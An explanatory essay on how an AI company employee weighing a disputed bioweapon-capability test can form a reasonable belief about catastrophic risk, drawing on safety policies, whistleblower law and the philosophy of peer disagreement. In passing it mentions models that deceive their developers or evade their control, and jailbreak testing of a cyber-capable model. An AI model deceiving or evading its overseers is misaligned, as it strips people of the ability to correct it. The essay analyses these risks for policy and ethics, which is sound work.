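# What an AI company employee can reasonably believe about catastrophic risk when experts disagree

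## What does the employee have to judge?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build artificial intelligence systems that some of their own staff regard as a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death or comparable loss. Outside experts disagree on how large that chance is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes such disagreement while accepting that powerful AI could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm. An employee who comes across worrying evidence at work therefore faces a problem that philosophers study under the name of disagreement and lawyers under the name of reasonable belief. A belief is reasonable if the person holds it sincerely and the evidence they have, or could readily get, supports it, even if it later proves false. How much an employee can reasonably believe depends first on what the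 belief is about.

Ruth, a hypothetical engineer, maintains the software her company uses to test new models. Nine days before a release, her colleagues test whether the latest model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. The model solves 22 of 40 tasks. The company treats a score of 24 as the sign that the model needs stronger safeguards.

Daniel, who designed the test, thinks the model's score of 24 out of 40 is too low. In six of the failed tasks, a software tool crashed before the model could finish, and a clean run might raise the score to 28. Hanna, a biologist on the same team, thinks the score is too high. Nine of the solved tasks have answers in scientific papers that the training data probably included, so the model may have memorised them. Without those nine, the model solved 15 of 31 tasks, or 48% instead of 60%. Both are careful people, and each has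 listened to the other's argument. Ruth has to decide what to believe about the score. She found the crashes in the logs herself, but she has no way of checking Hanna's biology.

### Models, tests and thresholds

Ruth's colleagues argue in terms that most of the industry now shares. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI system that takes a lot of data and computing power to produce and can then be used in many different products. Bommasani and colleagues call the most capable of these frontier models. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and a company uses it to judge what harm the model could cause or help someone else cause. The test may be a set of questions with known answers, a computer system to break into, or a trial of how much the model helps novices with a task. The result depends heavily on elicitation, which means testers' efforts to bring out the model's full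 ability through prompting, tools or further training. Daniel's complaint about the crashed tool is about elicitation.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. The policy also sets out what the company will do as its models approach a threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and eight named conditions under which they would halt development. The dangers these policies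 cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

The threshold at Ruth's company is defined by what people could do with the model in the world, not by a test score, so somebody had to decide that solving 24 of 40 tasks is a fair sign of that. Daniel and Hanna could settle their quarrel over the score and still disagree about whether it is a fair sign.

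The sentence itself may also be unclear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which later versions have replaced, set its threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic noted in April 2026 that readers could take this to mean twice the progress in what AI systems can do, or only twice the productivity of researchers. It then wrote the first meaning into the policy. Before that change, two employees who agreed on all the facts could have disagreed about whether a model had met the threshold.

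A risk report is a company's published argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Under Version 3.0, it had to cover how harm could occur, the evidence on what the models can do and how they behave, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. Capability evaluations are only one part of the argument. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, while the Californian statute SB 53 defines it numerically, with a threshold that LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains is more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage.

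### Four beliefs that come apart

Ruth might come to believe any of four things:

- The model has a dangerous capability.
- The planned release creates a material chance of catastrophe.
- The company's safeguards are inadequate.
- She should report the matter.

People slide from one of these to another in conversation, but evidence for one doesn't establish the others. Even if Daniel is right that the model can give an amateur real help with a weapon, the release is dangerous only if somebody wants that help, can obtain the materials and do the laboratory work, and gets past the safeguards. The test measured none of this. A model can also fall short of a threshold and still add to the danger by a route that the threshold leaves out. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, raised this worry about Anthropic's revised threshold for novel biological weapons, which depends only on whether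 a model can stand in for scarce human experts.

OpenAI took these questions one at a time when handling its Astra model in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI was describing the state of the evidence, without asserting whether Astra had reached that level. Before settling that question, it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

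OpenAI had settled the question by 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the model meets the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of attack-writing, but OpenAI shared Hanna's worry that material from the test had leaked into the training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In separate assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

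In the same document, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release, which required quite different evidence. When tested with attempts to talk it past its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An OpenAI employee could accept everything about V8 and still doubt the safeguards, because Astra did not refuse 8.5% of those requests, which left them for other filters and monitors to catch. The capability test results would not help resolve that doubt.

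Safeguards can also fail without revealing anything new about what a model can do. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in this filtering, up to April 2026. That is strong evidence that a safeguard was missing where the company meant to have one. Whether anyone came closer to a weapon depends on what the contractors asked and what the models could have told them. Similarly, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk, but this does not settle whether the risk was very low.

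Whether to report depends on what other people know as well as on what is true. If the manager who approves the release has seen only "22 out of 40", Ruth has good reason to pass on both the crashes and the leaked answers, even if she privately sides with Hanna. If the manager already knows all of this and has weighed it, Ruth may have nothing to add, at least to that manager, even if she firmly believes in the danger. Some reports need no view about danger. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy promised staff a way to report possible breaches, anonymously if they wished, and a company can breach its policy even if the model is harmless.

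### A 2% chance of disaster

In ordinary speech, people either believe a claim or they don't. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, which we can write as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain tomorrow thinks it is as likely to rain as not. Credences let Ruth say what she thinks without first deciding whether Daniel or Hanna is right.

Suppose she puts the chance that the model has the dangerous capability at 0.4. If it has, she thinks there is a 0.25 chance that somebody will try to use it for mass killing while the model is on the market, and a 0.2 chance that such a person would get past the safeguards and succeed. If the model lacks the capability, she takes the added danger to be negligible. Her credence in a catastrophe is then

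0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.02,

or 2%. Ruth thinks that the model probably lacks the capability. She thinks it very likely, at 98%, that the release will cause no disaster. She can still reasonably believe that there is a material risk, meaning one large enough to bear on the decision. If the disaster would kill a million people, a 2% chance of it amounts to 20,000 deaths on average, and nobody would board an aircraft with a one-in-fifty chance of crashing.

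Ruth can believe that there is a material risk without believing that there will be a catastrophe. She might have a credence of 0.9 in the first claim and 0.02 in the second. A colleague who answers her warning with "so you think this model is going to kill people" has mistaken the first claim for the second.

The same calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the dispute over the test. If Daniel's credence in the capability is 0.8 and Hanna's is 0.1, and the other figures stay the same, Daniel arrives at a 4% chance of catastrophe and Hanna at 0.5%, a difference of a factor of eight. Both think disaster unlikely, but even Hanna, who doubts the capability, might consider a one in two hundred chance of a million deaths material. Theories of disagreement address how far Ruth should move towards either of them.

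All these figures are invented, and real ones would be uncertain. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 similarly breaks down the risk from misaligned models (those whose workings a fully informed person would find clearly objectionable) into the probability that a problem occurs, times the harm if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Zvi calls this an accounting identity, true by definition and of doubtful use as long as nobody can measure the parts. That is a fair objection to the final number, but Ruth can still use the breakdown to see which part she and her colleagues disagree about.

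A credence of 2% can also come from doubt about the safety argument itself. Suppose Ruth is 90% sure that the company's case for safety is sound and thinks there is a 10% chance that it has a serious flaw. The chance of disaster is 0.1% if the case is sound and 20% if it is flawed. Her overall credence is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, again about 2%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the experts' argument is wrong.

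Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Zvi reads Anthropic's report as making a case for "very low" and then settling on "low" because its authors have become less certain. Axios also quotes the company as less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an internal system, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in ability. A risk estimate can properly go up when tests become less informative, even if no test has shown anything worse.

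One uneventful release is only weak evidence against a belief that it carried a 2% risk of disaster. Suppose Ruth puts the risk at 2%, a colleague puts it at 0.1%, and no disaster follows. Ruth gave that outcome a probability of 0.98 and the colleague gave it 0.999, so it barely favours the colleague's estimate. The evidence becomes stronger over many releases. If fifty releases each carry the same independent risk, the chance that all of them pass without disaster is 36% on Ruth's estimate and 95% on the colleague's, so fifty uneventful releases favour the colleague's estimate by about 2.6 to 1. An employee who has warned of a 2% risk at every launch for years should have lowered the number by then, unless the models have become more dangerous.

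### The view from inside

Ruth has information that outsiders lack, including the logs. According to Axios, Anthropic staff make heavy use of Model 2, which the company has no plans to release, so outsiders can only read about it. Version 3.0 of the company's policy also promised regular-clearance staff the unredacted final risk reports, while the public sees an edited version. This access can matter a good deal. When Zvi went through the August report claim by claim, he found several claims hard to evaluate as an outsider.

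But she sees only part of the company, partly by design. Anthropic's October 2024 plans for protecting more dangerous models included multiple clearance levels and separate permissions for each role, to guard against theft and malicious insiders. These restrictions make the company safer but limit what each employee knows. Ruth knows about the crashes, but she may not know how well the safeguards held up in testing, or whether the security team has seen anyone try to misuse earlier models. She therefore has much less support for her figures of 0.25 and 0.2 than for her capability figure, and she could improve them by asking.

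She depends on specialists for much of the rest. No one person is an expert in biology, software testing, security and the intentions of terrorists, so even Daniel and Hanna take most of the argument on trust. Confidentiality makes this dependence worse. An ordinary person who doubts one expert can ask another, but Ruth cannot simply send the test to a biologist at a university. Anthropic promised in Version 3.0 not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of an employer, to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. That promise does not allow staff to hand over the evidence, and an outsider who hears a concern without the evidence can do little to correct it.

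Employees of AI companies also often hold shares, or the promise of them, so a delayed launch may cost them money. Version 3.0 bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic, or a family tie, romance or shared home with anyone who works there. An employee with shares would fail that test. The employee's judgement still has value, since the policy relies on staff to object if the public version of a report leaves out too much. But the financial interest gives Ruth a reason to look twice at Hanna's reading, which is the one that lets the launch go ahead.

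Loyalty is harder to correct for because it can bias a person in either direction. Ruth likes both of her colleagues, and accepting Daniel's account means thinking that Hanna, whom she trusts, has misjudged a weapon. It may feel like betrayal to have doubts in a team that prides itself on shipping, or to stay calm among colleagues who already fear the worst. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the departing researcher's view, so loyalty to an employer does not always keep people quiet. If Ruth worked with those people, their agreement would be evidence for her only to the extent that they had reached their view independently of one another.

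## What does the law count as a reasonable belief?

Courts usually examine a belief like Ruth's when an employee reports a worry, the company dismisses or demotes her, and she sues. Whistleblower laws forbid this kind of retaliation, but most protect only employees who had good enough grounds for what they reported. Judges have therefore had to work out what good grounds are when informed people disagree, and Ruth can learn from their answers without going to court herself. A court could rule that the law protected her report even if Daniel was wrong about the model.

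### California's SB 53

If Ruth works in California, the law closest to her situation is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for giving information to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows either a breach of SB 53's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

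A catastrophic risk, in this law, is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's work on a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
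- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model, so Hanna's doubt about the test matters legally as well as scientifically. If the model only repeats what published papers explain, the company can argue that there is legally no catastrophic risk, whatever the model scores on the test. That argument is weaker if the model also corrects a novice's mistakes, which published papers don't do.

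The definition does not require a disaster to be probable. Ruth needs reasonable cause to believe in a danger that arises from a "material" risk, and SB 53 sets no percentage for "material". A one in fifty chance of a million deaths would seem to qualify, but 49 certain deaths with no other harm would not.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analyses a March 2025 draft of the law, which used the term "critical risk" and set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Under that draft, an employee needed only reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed such a risk. The final law halved the casualty threshold but added the "specific and substantial danger" test and the single-incident limit. It also narrowed the cyberattacks covered to those without meaningful human oversight.

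The March draft protected every employee, but the final law covers only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries caused by theft of a model or loss of control over it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and a California Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes.

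Daniel and Hanna almost certainly qualify. Ruth's position is less clear, because she maintains the testing software but doesn't judge the results. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered. It also describes a narrower reading that covers only safety team members who handle catastrophic risks, and expects that courts may have to choose between the two. Ruth's best argument is that keeping her software running is part of assessing the risk, because a crash can change the company's assessment.

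### Good faith and reasonable cause

SB 53 has a lower standard for anonymous reports made inside a company. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must provide a channel for covered employees to make these reports. To use it, an employee must believe "in good faith" that the information indicates a danger. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation, and its officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter.

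Good faith requires only an honest belief, so a person may use the internal channel even if the evidence does not support what they believe. Reasonable cause also requires supporting evidence.

| Type of report | Who may make it | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Danger, through the anonymous internal channel | Covered employees of large frontier developers | Good faith |
| Danger, with protection from retaliation | Covered employees | Reasonable cause to believe |
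| Breach of the law, with protection from retaliation | All employees | Reasonable cause to believe |

LawAI points out a gap between the two standards. Suppose Ruth honestly fears a catastrophe but has little evidence, and she uses the anonymous channel as the legislature intended. If her manager works out that she made the report and demotes her, she has no claim under SB 53's main protection, because she lacked reasonable cause. She should know which of the two standards her evidence meets before she relies on her anonymity.

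Ruth has another option if she is not a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, including SB 53. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its own published safety framework and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Ruth's company promised in its framework to repeat any test that failed for technical reasons, and it has not repeated the six crashed tasks, she can report that without taking a view on biological weapons. A misleading statement would be harder to establish. SB 53 exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a company that relied on Hanna's advice might well meet both conditions.

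In a lawsuit, Ruth would have to show that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her even without the report. That is hard to prove, so a company has good reason to challenge her belief instead and argue that the report never qualified for protection.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how employees are using these rights, because SB 53 exempts their reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must give the legislature a yearly summary of the reports with names removed. Other states have followed California, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. California later passed laws on independent AI audits in its 2026 session, according to WilmerHale's *California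 Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

### The disinterested observer

SB 53's phrase "specific and substantial danger" closely resembles one in the federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which protects government employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Federal cases on that act suggest how a California judge might read SB 53, but they interpret a different statute, written for a different kind of employer, and are not binding. SB 53 also contains an instruction to interpret it liberally, so a California court could be more generous to employees than the federal courts have been.

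The leading test comes from the case of John White, who managed education programmes at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. In May 1992, he told Air Force officials that new quality standards for colleges teaching on the base were too burdensome and would reduce what airmen could study. His supervisor lost confidence in him and moved him to another job. White claimed that he had disclosed "gross mismanagement", which the act also covers. The Merit Systems Protection Board, the tribunal for such complaints, ruled for him because he knew the programme well and other employees in similar positions shared his belief.

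In *LaChance v. White* (1999), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the Board's decisions, held that this was not enough. The Department of Justice's *White v. Lachance*, a brief defending that ruling before the Supreme Court, quotes the test. The test is whether a disinterested observer, with the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily find out, could reasonably conclude that the government's actions showed gross mismanagement. Colleagues' agreement "may be of some relevance", but the Board must also examine the conduct itself. The Justice Department compared this to a police search, where a court should examine the basis for a suspicion and not find probable cause just because several officers share it.

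Under this test, Ruth's interests don't count, because the observer owns no shares in the company and feels no loyalty to Daniel or Hanna. It also matters little that three engineers agreed with her at lunch, unless they had reasons the observer could weigh.

The observer knows everything that Ruth knows, including Hanna's point about the published answers, so Ruth cannot strengthen her case by leaving that point out. The observer also knows what Ruth could readily have found out. Suppose Daniel had already rerun the six tasks and the model had failed them all. If Ruth could have learned this by sending him a single message, a court could hold it against her even though she never sent one. The observer does not know information that the company keeps behind a security clearance Ruth lacks, because she could not readily have obtained it.

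On the natural reading of "could", the observer does not have to agree with Ruth. It is enough that a reasonable person with these facts could reach her conclusion, even if another would reach Hanna's.

### Is a danger still a danger if experts dispute it?

White's case returned to the Federal Circuit five years later, and this time he lost because experts disagreed. In *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), the judges held that a lawful policy amounts to gross mismanagement only if the error is "not debatable among reasonable people". White knew of 22 letters of complaint from 13 colleges, but at least 50 colleges took part in the programme, and some of the complaints concerned only parts of it. The Air Force later abandoned the standards, but that did not help him, because a policy can still be debatable when it is dropped. His own lawyer conceded that reasonable people could disagree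 about the standards.

The standard was slightly less harsh than it sounds, because an employee did not need to show that everyone thought the policy a mistake. The judges observed that not every policy-maker is a reasonable person. They also judged the employee only on information available at the time. If that information showed beyond debate that the policy was a mistake, the agency could not later defeat the claim with evidence the employee could not reasonably have obtained.

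If this limit applied to catastrophic risk, Ruth would probably lose once the company called Hanna as a witness. Almost any warning about a new AI model would fail in the same way, because some competent person will usually disagree with it.

The Federal Circuit has rejected that extension in cases about public danger. In 2003, Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told a reporter and a congressional staff member that her force's shortage of money and officers put the public at risk. The Department of the Interior removed her from her post. The Board rejected her claim because the budget was a policy question "over which reasonable minds might differ".

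In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit sent the case back because the Board had confused two categories. The 2004 limit concerned gross mismanagement, which Congress had listed separately from danger to public health or safety. Chambers did disagree with a policy, but she might also have disclosed a danger that resulted from it. A later Federal Circuit opinion, available on FindLaw, quotes a provision with the same structure, under which a communication about a lawful policy decision is protected only if the employee reasonably believes that it shows something more, such as a legal violation or a substantial and specific danger.

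The cases differ in what the employee had to believe. Under the 2004 ruling, White had to reasonably believe that an error was beyond debate, which nobody can do while knowing that experts are debating it. Chambers had to reasonably believe that there was a danger, and that is possible even for someone who knows that others dispute it.

Expert disagreement still matters in a case about danger. If every biologist who had examined the test sided with Hanna, and gave reasons that Ruth could not answer, a disinterested observer might be unable to reach Ruth's conclusion. But one competent expert who disagreed with Ruth would not defeat her case, as long as the observer could reasonably accept Daniel's account.

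### How likely, how soon and how bad

The judges in the Chambers case also named three factors for recognising a substantial and specific danger: how likely the harm is, when it may occur, and how serious it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not qualify. A harm in the near future counts for much more than one in the distant future.

They illustrated the distinction with two examples from a Senate committee's 1978 report on the earlier law. An Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency is not doing enough for the environment has no protection, but a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is protected.

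When Chambers's case returned to the Federal Circuit, *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2010) held that the act protected one of her statements to the newspaper, that accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The harm had already happened, the statement identified its cause, and her expertise in public safety made her belief more reasonable. The Board's two members had disagreed about whether the statement deserved protection, but their disagreement did not prevent her from winning the point. In January 2011, the Board ordered the government to reinstate her with back pay, according to JURIST's *Employee protection board orders reinstatement of US Park Police chief* (2011).

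Ruth cannot point to past accidents. Her case is closer to an older one that the judges cited in 2010. A designer of body armour for soldiers had complained that real mines were much more powerful than the ones the Army had told him to design for, and the Board protected him because soldiers who relied on the armour would be in grave danger. Like Daniel, he argued that an official measure made a product look safer than it was.

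Likelihood is the weakest part of Ruth's case. She put the chance of a catastrophe at 2%. Even if she were certain the model had the dangerous capability, her other two estimates would raise that to only 5% (0.25 × 0.2). The company's lawyer would say that a disaster requires a would-be murderer who also gets past the safeguards, and would call those conditions speculative. Ruth's lawyer could answer with the example of the nuclear engineer. An inadequate cooling system may run for years without hurting anyone, and causes a disaster only when something else also goes wrong. The Senate committee still treated the engineer as a clear case for protection, so "likely" can hardly mean more likely than not.

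The expected number of deaths may help her less than she hopes. The law requires a danger to be both substantial and specific. The judges used likelihood and timing to assess whether a danger is specific, and the seriousness of the harm to assess whether it is substantial. A 2% chance of a million deaths works out to 20,000 expected deaths, but that figure does not make a vague account of how they would occur any more specific. The judges gave no formula for weighing the factors, so a court could still accept a lower probability when the harm is enormous.

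The timing strengthens her position because the release is nine days away. An employee who warned about a model the company might build in five years would be in a weaker position.

The outcome could depend on how Ruth words her report. "We are not taking biological weapons seriously enough" is the same kind of complaint the environmental official made. She would do better to write that a software tool crashed in six tasks, that the recorded score of 22 is two short of the company's threshold, that a clean run might raise it to 28, and that the company plans to release the model in nine days. She should also include Hanna's belief that the model had seen some of the answers, because a court will treat Ruth as having known about that objection, and including it shows that she considered it.

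### Rules in other laws

Courts applying the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law that protects employees who report corporate fraud, use a two-part test. In *Harp v. Charter Communications* (2009), a federal appeals court held that the employee must actually believe there was a violation, and that a reasonable person with the same training and experience could believe it in the same circumstances. The second part would help Ruth with the biology, since nobody would expect a software engineer to see what Hanna sees. It would hold Ruth to a higher standard on the logs, which she is trained to read. If Hanna raised an alarm based on an elementary mistake in biology, she could not plead the same ignorance.

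British law is more forgiving in one respect. A worker must reasonably believe that the information "tends to show" a wrong or a danger. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), a lecturer reported what he took to be a crime by a predecessor, and the Court of Appeal held that his belief could be reasonable even if there had been no crime. In *Soh v Imperial College* (2015), an appeal tribunal distinguished believing that something is true from believing that information tends to show it. The law can therefore protect workers who pass on information they are in no position to assess. Ruth, who is in much the same position, could doubt that the model is dangerous and still reasonably believe that the crash logs tend to show that it may be.

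To be protected under the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive, an employee must have had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true at the time of the report. An employee who makes an honest and reasonable mistake is still protected. But the directive covers breaches of EU law, so it may not cover a danger that breaks no rule.

The US Congress has been considering an AI Whistleblower Protection Act since 2025. The bill would cover employees nationwide who reasonably believe that a company is failing to deal properly with a substantial and specific danger from AI. Federal protection was still only a proposal in August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged Congress to expand it. Federal law could also weaken California's protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year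 preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, and California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Does the standard suit uncertain risks?

LawAI argues that SB 53's threshold will discourage people from reporting. AI's risks are new and uncertain, so an employee can rarely say how much harm would follow, let alone whether it would exceed 50 deaths in a single incident. A model that contributed to hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might never meet the definition. New York's law, by comparison, can protect a warning about serious harm to one person. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that the law's many qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive. An employee who might win after three years in court may reasonably decide to keep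 quiet.

There is also a good case for a demanding standard. The Federal Circuit acknowledged in 2008 that any decision about a police budget could be said to create some risk to the public, and the same is true of any decision to release a powerful AI model. If a sincere worry were enough, anyone who lost an argument about a launch could claim protection for continuing to argue. The judges in White's first appeal warned that the federal act was not "a weapon in arguments over policy". False alarms also take up the time of officials, who LawAI thinks still need more technical expertise to judge the true ones. LawAI sees an advantage in SB 53's narrow coverage because the employees it protects are likely to make better-informed reports.

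These arguments support requiring specific evidence much more strongly than they support requiring high probability. Ruth can name the tool that crashed, the tasks it affected and the date of the release, and an investigator can check all three, but no one at the company can measure the chance that a buyer will attempt mass murder. A court that protected only warnings of probable disasters would exclude nearly every warning about catastrophic risk, including most of the sound ones.

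## How far should disagreement lower one's confidence?

A court could protect Ruth's report if a reasonable person could accept Daniel's account of the test, but that doesn't settle how confident she should be. She puts the chance that the model has the dangerous capability at 0.4, while Daniel puts it at 0.8 and Hanna at 0.1. All three have heard the same arguments. Philosophers have debated since at least the 1990s whether people in this position should move their estimates towards one another's, and how far.

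### Evidence about one's own judgement

Much of the debate starts from an example in Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), in which he and four friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly. He works out in his head that each person owes $43, but one of his friends gets $45. Over many past dinners, when their answers differed, each was right as often as the other. Neither is tired tonight, and neither has had more wine than the other. Christensen thinks he should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43.

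He has learned that at least one of them made a mistake, and that it may well have been him, without learning anything new about the bill. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well one has judged the evidence. The bill is first-order evidence because it bears directly on the question, as Ruth's crash logs do on the model's score.

Higher-order evidence matters even to someone who has made no mistake. Christensen describes a doctor who has just worked out a patient's dose when she learns that she earlier took a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. She may be in the other 1%, but she can't tell on her own, so she should ask somebody to check the dose. Daniel faces a much milder version of her problem when he learns that Hanna, who is as careful as he is, interprets the test differently.

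How seriously Daniel should take this depends on whether Hanna is his epistemic peer, someone about as well informed and as likely to be right on the question as he is. They could be peers even though Daniel knows more about the software and Hanna knows more about the biology, because these advantages may cancel out. Often nobody can tell who is better placed to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) compares this to guessing people's weight. Two people rarely weigh exactly the same, but if you can't tell who is heavier, you have to treat their weights as equal.

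Under a principle called Independence, Daniel must assess Hanna's credentials in a way "independent of the reasoning behind one's own initial belief", in the wording that Croce quotes in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*. He may discount her opinion if she had a fever that day or never saw the logs, but he can't call her a poor judge of tests just because she thinks the score is too high and he thinks it is too low.

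### Splitting the difference

Conciliationism is the view that disagreement with a peer should move one's credence towards the peer's. Its best-known form is the equal weight view, on which Daniel should give Hanna's opinion the same weight as his own. If they average their credences, both end up at 0.45.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends this view with the example of two friends at a racetrack. They regard each other as equally good judges, and they watch a long series of close finishes without ever hearing the official results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that he was right whenever they disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements he would conclude that he had been right about seventy times and was clearly the better judge. He would have reached this conclusion only by comparing his friend's opinions with his own, which Elga considers absurd.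 Daniel or Hanna would make the same mistake by giving their own reading extra weight because it was theirs.

In a medical case from Christensen, two doctors disagree about a dying patient. One is 65% confident in diagnosis A, which calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other is 65% confident in diagnosis B, which calls for a different treatment. The first doctor knows that his colleague is slightly more reliable. He should treat for B, as most people would see at once if they imagined being the patient. So he should move more than halfway to his colleague's view when his colleague is slightly more reliable, and it is hard to see why he should stop short of halfway when they are equally reliable.

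The equal weight view doesn't require anyone to take absurd answers seriously. If Christensen's friend had said that each person owed $450, more than the whole bill, he could have ignored her. Elga's explanation is that your confidence should match how likely you would have thought yourself to be right, before working through the problem, if you had known that the two of you would disagree in this way. You would have expected an answer that seemed absurd to be wrong. Similarly, Daniel could disregard Hanna if she told him that the model had solved 50 of the 40 tasks.

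Critics object that conciliationism leads to widespread scepticism. Able people disagree about nearly everything in politics, philosophy and the less settled sciences, so a consistent conciliationist would seem to have few convictions left. Elga replies that people in these disputes seldom count each other as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these too. If Ann set those disagreements aside, she would have no basis for judging Beth's reliability on moral questions.

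Elga accepts that people will then defer mostly to those who already share their outlook. In an AI company, an engineer who thinks AI catastrophe is science fiction and one who thinks it is the danger of the century could permanently dismiss each other's views. Daniel and Hanna, however, agree about what the threshold is for and why testing matters, and disagree about fifteen tasks. Their dispute is much more like the restaurant bill case than the abortion case, so Elga's reply doesn't justify either of them in ignoring the other.

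Another reply is to accept some of the scepticism. Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view but doesn't count the scepticism against it. He finds it quite plausible that most people are too confident of their controversial opinions.

### Holding firm

On the steadfast view, it is sometimes reasonable to keep one's confidence unchanged when a peer disagrees. Peter van Inwagen disagreed about politics with people who knew every argument he knew and were at least as good at judging them. In a passage that Christensen quotes, he supposes that he must have "some sort of incommunicable insight" that they lack. The idea has some plausibility, since an engineer who has worked with a model for months may notice that something is wrong with it long before she can say what.

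But Hanna may also have an insight that she can't put into words. The philosopher Richard Feldman illustrates the problem with two people at a window. One sees the dean standing in the middle of the quad, and the other, whose eyesight is just as good, sees nobody there. Neither can share the experience with the other, yet both should become much less sure. A private hunch gives someone grounds to favor his own view only if he has some reason to think that his hunches are better than the other person's, such as a record of past hunches that came true.

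Kelly's earlier work defended steadfastness on other grounds. When two peers disagree, he argued, their opinions cancel out and leave only the original evidence, so whoever read that evidence correctly has no reason to become less confident. This view rightly treats good reasoning better than bad, but Daniel and Hanna each believe they read the evidence correctly. Christensen imagines a diner who got $43 while seventeen expert calculators at the table all got $45. It would be grossly irrational for him to stay just as confident, even if $43 were right.

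Kelly changed his mind, and his 2010 paper contains a similar case. A mathematician proves a famous conjecture and correctly sees that the proof works. She shows it to her colleagues one at a time, making sure they don't influence each other, and they all judge it unsound. She should now be less confident than she was before she consulted them, even though the proof is correct.

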